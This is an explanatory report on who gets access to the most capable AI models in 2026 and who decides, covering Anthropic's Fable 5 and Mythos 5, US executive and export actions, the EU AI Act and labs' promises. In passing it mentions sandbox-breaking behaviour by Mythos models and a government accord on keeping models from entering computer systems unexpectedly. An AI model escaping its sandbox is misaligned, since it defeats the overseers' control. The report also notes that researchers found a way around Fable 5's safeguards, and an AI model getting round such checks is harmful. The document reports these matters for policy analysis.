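# What AI labs owe the public in access to their most capable models, and who should decide

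## What does it mean to give the public access to a model?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models and sell access to them. Customers use the models through an app or connect their own software to them through a programming interface (an API). For several years, anybody could usually sign up for the strongest model a company had announced. But in 2026, companies gave some models first, or only, to organisations they had vetted, because those models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government also began to intervene in releases. People now disagree about what these companies owe the public and who should decide.

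That disagreement is possible because a developer can build a capability without delivering it. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The weights are stored on computers that the developer owns or rents, and finishing the training does not oblige the developer to give anyone access. Outsiders who do get access normally send requests to those computers without receiving the weights, so the developer can decide what to send back, even for each individual request.

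### One model under two names

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly used this freedom on 9 June 2026, when it launched one underlying model as two products. It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical account of the model and its tests.

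The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the software around the weights. When someone sends Fable 5 a request, a set of classifiers (separate, smaller AI systems) checks whether it concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. If a classifier flags the request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply instead, and the user sees a notice saying so. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic tuned Fable's classifiers to catch some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, a drawback it acknowledged at launch. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8.

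### From internal use to open weights

The two products occupy only part of a range of access that runs from the lab's own staff to anyone with the right hardware.

The narrowest form of access is internal use. Every model goes through this stage, and labs can do substantial work during it. Anthropic reports that its protein design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by a factor of about ten. Some writers use "deployment" for any use of a model, including use inside the lab, and "release" only for use by outsiders. The distinction is useful because a lab can deploy a model for months without releasing it.

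Government access takes two forms. Officials may examine a model to judge its risks. The UK's AI Security Institute did so with Fable 5, spending a short period before launch trying to get round its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to future models for the same purpose. Officials may also use a model for the state's own work, which gives them its capabilities and not only knowledge about it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that governments were among the more than 200 organisations to which Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, by early June.

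Vetted access means that outsiders can use a model only after someone has checked and approved them. Mythos 5 is this report's running example. OpenAI also used vetted access on 5 November 2026, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of an access tier called Daybreak Red, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Sometimes the government approves the customers. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, described a June release that OpenAI limited to customers the US administration had cleared.

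Vetted access also comes in grades. Anthropic planned a biology programme whose members would get the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on, the reverse of what a Glasswing partner has. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5.2, the November successor, scan their code through a product called Claude Security without going through verification. This gives them partial access, since they benefit from the model's bug-hunting only for the jobs that the product does.

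General release means that any member of the public can use the model, free or for a price. Fable 5 is a general release with some abilities blocked. A general release in full would have nothing blocked, but it is hard to find a recent model that meets that standard. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests. But Anthropic has put classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models, and it also trains models to decline some dangerous requests. "In full" is therefore best read as holding back nothing that most users would notice.

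The last step, open weights, differs in kind because the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it, and train the safeguards out of it. The developer can no longer watch what users do, charge them for each request or withdraw the model. Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off for every customer in June 2026, three days after launch, but it could not have done so if strangers had already copied the weights. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), TecAdmin's roundup of that month's releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, lists eight models, none of which came with open weights.

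### The conditions attached

Short of open weights, the developer can attach conditions, and these shape what a user receives as much as the kind of release does.

Price is the most obvious limit on access. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). That was twice the price of Opus 4.8 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) but less than half that of Mythos Preview. By November the price had fallen to $8 and $40, and users who could afford double that rate could get a faster mode.

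Usage caps also limit access, but less visibly. Citing limited computing capacity, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks at launch, after which subscribers would have to buy credits. For one week after the model returned from suspension on 1 July, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and might use up that share before the week ended.

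On 12 June, a US government order made nationality a condition of access by barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

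Identity checks are spreading for other reasons. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Claude users would need government-issued identification for "certain capabilities", and that some of them worried about what would happen to the data. Anthropic accepts an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, may ask for a live selfie, and refuses photocopies and digital IDs. This is a nuisance for most people, but it excludes anyone without such a document, whatever their purpose. Several conditions can also apply at once. The Cyber Verification Program is open only to paying customers, so a volunteer who maintains free software and uses the Free plan must buy a subscription or set up billing before joining.

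Business customers must also accept data retention. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, and says it will not train on the data. A firm that has promised its clients to store nothing may have to break that promise to use the model. By November Anthropic was preparing a system to address this by running the safety checks on data in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some verified cyber customers can keep an existing exemption, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

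Finally, labs ban certain uses. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. Fable 5 has classifiers that enforce part of this ban by passing requests about frontier model development, such as designing specialised AI chips, to an Opus model. Anthropic says it worries that it might speed up developers who lack adequate safeguards. The ban also serves its commercial interest, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters.

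### How the public came to expect access

Labs were holding models back long before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about malicious uses. In what it called a staged release, the company first published a version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), then one with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the pauses were for studying risks and benefits as the models grew.

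By August, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model before OpenAI released it. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling did too, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had published by then. This is weak evidence for either side of the debate over GPT-2, since the model was weak by later standards. OpenAI completed its staged release even though other developers had since released larger models, because it wanted a complete test case for the makers of more powerful systems.

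OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights but withheld those of most of its successors. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through an API, at first to people on a waiting list, and in November 2022 it opened ChatGPT to anyone who made an account. General release through an interface became normal, and the term "staged release" became less precise. *Staged release*, a forum post on the practice, lists three things the term had come to cover: offering a weaker version first, admitting a small number of users first, or launching with some functions switched off. The post gives all three only lukewarm support because new models rarely went far beyond what was already available, but it acknowledges that staging would matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible.

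Anthropic judged in April 2026 that something like this had happened. It announced Mythos Preview as a "step change" in capability and confined it to Project Glasswing. Labs continued to release other models generally, and most of those in TecAdmin's list are open to any paying customer. But the public could no longer assume that a lab's strongest model was the one on sale.

### A gap in time and a gap in ability

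Whether the public has access to a model depends on which people one means, what they want to use it for, and the date. On 9 June 2026, a programmer with a company budget more or less had access to Anthropic's strongest model. A biology student mostly did not, because Anthropic was temporarily sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The 95% figure is an average over all sessions, so it doesn't show that a virologist would run into blocks all day while a novelist might never see one. Security testers, who attack clients' systems with their permission, got the weaker model for the core of that work unless a vetted organisation employed them.

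Two measurements are better. One is the head start, the time during which the first users have a capability that the public lacks. Glasswing partners had a head start from April to June on most of what Mythos-class models can do, less than three months according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's own staff had a longer one, since the model already existed in March, when a data leak revealed it.

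The other is a gap in ability, the difference on a given day between what first users can do with the lab's best model and what the public can do. This gap varies widely by task. On ExploitBench, which tests skill at turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, as The Decoder reported. Fable 5 hands such work to Opus 4.8, so the public's score is roughly 40%. On a November test of scientific research tasks, by contrast, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. These are Anthropic's own figures. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the launch, found no independent evaluations of Mythos 5, though the testing firm Artificial Analysis did rank Fable 5, with its fallback to Opus 4.8, above every other model on its general index.

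The two gaps can close at different times. With GPT-2, both closed in nine months, as the public went from a model about one-twelfth the size of the original to the original itself. With Mythos, the gap in time closed quickly for coding, writing and analysis but has not closed for writing exploits. Anthropic has set no date for giving the public that ability, so the length of the head start is unknown. The first users may also get a newer model when the public gets access. On the day the public received Fable 5, Glasswing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

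The gap in ability also changes over time. In September Anthropic let Fable 5.1 do some of the vulnerability searches that Fable 5 had blocked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 had. Blocked biology requests now go to a newer model, Opus 5. Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, although the model for vetted users has improved twice since then. Fewer members of the public now run into the cyber block, but those who do are further behind the vetted users than they were in the summer.

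## Who decides today which people get the strongest models?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing in April 2026. The company itself judged the danger, decided on the restriction and chose the partners. By the end of the year, US officials had influenced both release dates and partner lists, although Congress had passed no law giving them that role. Access to the strongest models now depends on company policy, an executive order, export controls, private requests and voluntary pledges, and outsiders can't tell who made some of these decisions.

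### The labs' own rules

The oldest of these arrangements is the safety framework, a document in which a developer commits to certain tests and safeguards. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three work in much the same way. The company lists abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which each would call for stronger safeguards. It then tests its new models and decides whether they have reached that level and whether its safeguards are good enough.

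OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, has two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change.

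The company running the tests knows the model best and can act within hours. But it also sets the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, and loses revenue if it has. The frameworks mostly cover whether a release is safe enough. If it isn't, they give little guidance on how the company should choose which hospitals, banks or software firms get the model while everyone else waits.

### Executive Order 14409

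The US government had some access to unreleased models before 2026. Its standards agency, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and had no provision for telling the public about the tests. An October 2023 executive order had given federal agencies some similar tasks, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

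The administration returned to the subject after Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it spent about ten weeks in the spring working with several departments as they developed their approach, so a company the new rules would affect also had a part in shaping them. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and Section 3 contains the provisions on model releases (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

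The process begins with a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

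The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director sets the threshold or decides which models meet it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored.

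A voluntary framework for developers comes next. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the developer's secrets. The developer can also work with the government to choose which partners get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

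The 30 days run before the release to partners, which may come well before the release to the public. Suppose a lab wants to give a covered model to a hundred infrastructure companies on 1 October. Officials could have it from 1 September and help choose the companies during that month. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

The order also gives the government a role in distributing models. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, states and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

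The last clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, because a licensing scheme would need a basis in statute. The order does not invoke such a basis, and courts would soon have stopped a scheme that lacked one.

"Voluntary" is still too simple a description. A company that declines to hand over its model can't refuse the "covered frontier model" label, because the NSA assesses models whether or not their makers take part (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made the same complaint. The disclaimer also applies only to Section 3. A later clause preserves the authority other laws give federal departments, including the power to control exports, which the government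 used ten days after the signing.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners on 9 June. Neither the classified benchmark nor the voluntary framework existed yet. On 12 June the government placed both models under export controls with immediate effect, barring all foreign nationals. Anthropic then shut both models down for everyone.

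Officials cited national security. According to Anthropic, the directive was prompted by a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that US officials were worried more generally that people could misuse frontier models to automate cyberattacks or speed up work on biological weapons. The Commerce Department was particularly concerned about access by foreign nationals.

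Anthropic complied, but it disputed that the report had revealed a new danger. It ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that they could do what Fable 5 had done. Its argument is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown didn't stop attackers from doing what the report described, because they could have used one of the other models.

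I find no reason in this account to think the worry was foolish at the time, though.

Anthropic ran the tests itself and published the results more than two weeks after the directive. On 12 June, officials had just learned of a weakness in the safeguards and could not know its extent. Their remedy is harder to defend, because export controls sort users by nationality, while anyone, American or foreign, could have exploited such a weakness.

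Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong, which leaves unclear why the first set had justified a shutdown. Axios could not establish which technical or policy changes had settled the Commerce Department's concerns.

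The government let access resume in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on Fable 5, which returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the broader set of American and foreign partners in Glasswing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it did not create any preclearance requirement.

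Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It will tell officials promptly about significant ways round its safeguards, and show them its reports on misuse before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
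- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for such bypasses. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic said it was doing this because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It also asked for binding rules, applied equally to all frontier developers through a transparent process.

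### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners would get the new models at first. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and it shared the partners' details with the authorities, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

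Accounts differ on how large a role the government played. Sharing a list of customers with the government gives it less control than asking its permission for each one. But Axios wrote of "approved customers", and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described entities "vetted by the federal government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also understood the government to be choosing customers. He wrote that he didn't object to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

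OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards wider availability and said this degree of government control should not become permanent. It worried that the process would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the announcement.

The government ordered Fable 5's developer to comply with its directive, whereas it requested the GPT-5.6 restriction and OpenAI agreed. It is hard to judge how free OpenAI was to refuse, since the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier. Neither case went through the process in Executive Order 14409, because the agencies had not finished designing it. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the pattern as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.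 Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had in effect set up an involuntary system of preapproval, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The two cases show that the government could delay a release. They are weaker evidence that the executive order created such a system, since the administration used export controls in one case and persuasion in the other.

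### Who approves the partners?

In July attention shifted from single releases to the partner programmes. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed CNBC's report that the partner lists of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

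The only evidence for a standing requirement is therefore the word of two unnamed sources, which officials have denied. The evidence that the government has approved partners at least once is stronger, because Anthropic itself said that it restored Mythos 5 to US organisations in June after the government's approval. The denial may also be true in a narrow sense. A lab could be free to stay out of Gold Eagle but expect trouble if it did, and outsiders could not tell whether its participation was voluntary. Whether officials should have this power is covered in "Who should decide, and by what procedure?"

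### A framework the public cannot read

Published rules could have settled some of this, but the administration has not released its AI framework. An official said in August that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) found that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

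*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the unpublished rules were mainly large ones, while developers of open-source models were largely left out. Knowing the review process is a commercial advantage because a company can plan a release around it, while a smaller rival has to guess. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the rules to be published.

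There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret, because a public set of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Tech Policy Press accepted that some technical detail should stay classified, but suggested that officials publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they were under review.

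Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for documents on the government's AI evaluation framework. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026) read them and, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

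*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were also asking for answers in early October. A week later the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what this left unknown, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. News reports up to early December don't indicate that it has been published since.

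Several critics now say the system amounts to licensing, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That charge is hard to test because the framework's text is unpublished. If the framework lets a lab release a covered model over the government's objection, the critics are wrong about the rules, though they may still be right that labs are under pressure. The executive order doesn't settle the point, because it has no procedure for what happens if officials examine a model for 30 days and dislike what they find. In June, Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, had asked for clear expectations about how companies must act on such findings. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital left off a partner list could not use it to challenge the decision.

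### The White House accord

While the framework stayed secret, the administration made a second arrangement in public. At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He has also encouraged the industry to police itself.

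In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The NSA's director determines which models are covered, so intelligence officials hold two of the main federal positions on frontier AI.

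Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to the White House's account, reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep its models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

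The accord is about whether a company keeps its own systems under control, and none of these milestones concerns who gets a model. The company hires the people who do the checking or appoints them to its board. An auditor may find problems that the staff missed, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release or widen access to a model. It therefore doesn't change the labs' discretion over access or the government's informal influence on it.

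### Congress has not acted

Only Congress could turn these arrangements into a licensing system with a clear legal basis, or forbid one. In July, the Congressional Research Service told members they could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. By early December, Congress had done neither.

A Senate draft bill is the proposal that bears most directly on access. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The administration has so far exercised that blocking power through export controls and requests. Putting it into statute would at least let companies know which law applied to them.

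Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. The bill deals with transparency, audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new duties in these areas. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

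Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Their leaders have promised more oversight, and some Republicans also want tighter rules. But lawmakers have no clear consensus on what a final law should include or whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump, who would have to sign any bill unless Congress overrode his veto, has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

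### The European Union's power over its market

The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts that apply to general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

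The Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand access to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but it sets a fine for refusing of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American framework, by contrast, is voluntary on paper, and outsiders can't measure the pressure on developers to comply.

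The Commission has power only over models that a developer offers in the EU. It had no say over the American directive that cut Europeans off from Fable 5 in June, and it can't require Anthropic to admit a European hospital to Glasswing.

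## Does a lab owe the public anything when it builds a very capable model?

The European Commission can press a developer to withdraw a model, and US officials delayed or interrupted access to several models in June 2026. But those powers don't let officials order a lab to put its best model on sale. A lab might still have a moral duty to the public, or have taken one on through its promises. Whether it does depends on what the duty would require.

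### Four separate duties

A lab might have a duty to release the model so that people can use it themselves. It might have a duty to share the benefits in some other form, such as medicines, money or safer software. It might also have a duty to disclose what the model can do, or a duty not to use the model against the public's interests, for example by manipulating an election.

A lab can meet one of these duties and fail another. Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. If the drug design work its staff did with Mythos 5 leads to a treatment, patients will benefit without using the model. A lab could also sell a model to everyone while saying almost nothing about what it can do.

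An argument for one duty may not support another. For example, if a model can break into the software that banks use, that is a good reason to warn the banks but hardly a reason to give everyone the model.

The duties also differ in how much they require of a lab. Nearly everyone accepts some version of the duty not to use a model against people, since owning software doesn't entitle a company to commit fraud with it. (Whether a lab may use a withheld model to gain a lawful advantage is a harder question, covered in "May a lab use capabilities that it keeps from the public?") Disclosure requires a lab to give up some of its secrets. Release requires more, because the lab can no longer choose its customers and, if it publishes the weights, can never take the model back.

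### The case against a duty to release

The case against this duty starts from ownership. The lab paid for the computers, staff and electricity, and it owns the weights. We don't usually think that making something obliges the maker to sell it. A novelist may leave a manuscript unpublished, and a carmaker may scrap a prototype that drivers would have loved.

American law is much the same. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a private trader's right to choose whom it deals with, provided it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. A contract needs the consent of both parties, and a duty to release a model would override the lab's.

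In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a medical researcher who makes a new substance that treats a disease and will sell it only on his own terms. Nozick argued that the researcher doesn't make anybody worse off, because without him the treatment would not exist. Likewise, a lab that keeps a model to itself leaves the public where it would have been if the lab had never built it.

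The one limit Nozick accepted is that nobody may take resources for themselves if this leaves others worse off than before, so the owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes. The researcher stays within the limit because other people can get the same chemicals. A lab's position is a little less clear because, although copying a web page leaves the page where it was, buying chips leaves fewer for everyone else. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Still, the labs pay for their chips, and several have trained strong models, so it would take more evidence to show that one lab's purchases have left the public worse off.

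In practice, a duty to release finished models would also give a cautious lab a reason not to build them, or to keep them secret.

This case is strong, but it covers only the decision whether to release a model. Owning a model doesn't entitle a lab to use it against people or to hide its dangers, even if the lab is free not to sell it. A lab can also give up some of its freedom, most obviously by making a promise.

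### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and made unusually broad promises. Fortune (2026) traced the changes in OpenAI's mission through its yearly filings. In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and that it didn't need to make a financial return. It also said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, which is close to accepting a duty of disclosure. OpenAI dropped that language from later versions of its mission.

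In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to using its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promises to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another party's interests first. OpenAI does not promise in the Charter to release its models, and even in 2018 it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research.

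More recent statements come closer to promising access. In 2025 OpenAI said it wanted to make its services "broadly available to all of humanity". In April 2026 Altman wrote that the goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". But he also foresaw periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning that users might be able to do less while society prepared for new dangers. That exception is so wide that it is hard to say OpenAI broke its word when it limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. But Altman also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, so OpenAI clearly owes an explanation for the limit.

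OpenAI gained from making these statements. It raised donations as a charity with a stated purpose, and charity law exists partly to stop an organisation from taking money for one purpose and spending it on another. That is a reason to hold OpenAI to the statements even if they are aims rather than promises, and even if a promise to "humanity" is not made to any particular person.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce this in court. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use gifts for a stated purpose, by turning itself into a profit-making business. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the change while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she wrote that whether such a trust existed "remains a toss-up", though she thought the public interest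 at stake justified an early trial. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit without any court deciding what its founding mission requires. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors who found the claim late were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its obligations, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. The jury was advisory, and the judge adopted its finding two days later. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal, but as of August the court had not granted it and had sent the whole case to mediation.

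State attorneys general have done more than the court to give the promises legal force. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's new structure, in which the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. In return, OpenAI agreed that the company would follow the Charter's principles and that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. It also agreed that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

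Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that the boards would be hard to hold to account for safety because neither mission statement mentions it. The conditions partly address his concern. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) includes the same rule about directors and requires it to appear in the company's certificate of incorporation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain later called this a critical foundational requirement in its *November update*. Its earlier *An Open Letter* had argued that the original restructuring plan would betray the public, OpenAI's legal beneficiary.

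None of the conditions Delaware announced requires OpenAI to release anything. They let the safety committee stop a model, but not make the company offer one. The nonprofit gets access to the company's models and research for its charitable work. That could help the public a great deal, but the benefit would come through the nonprofit's projects.

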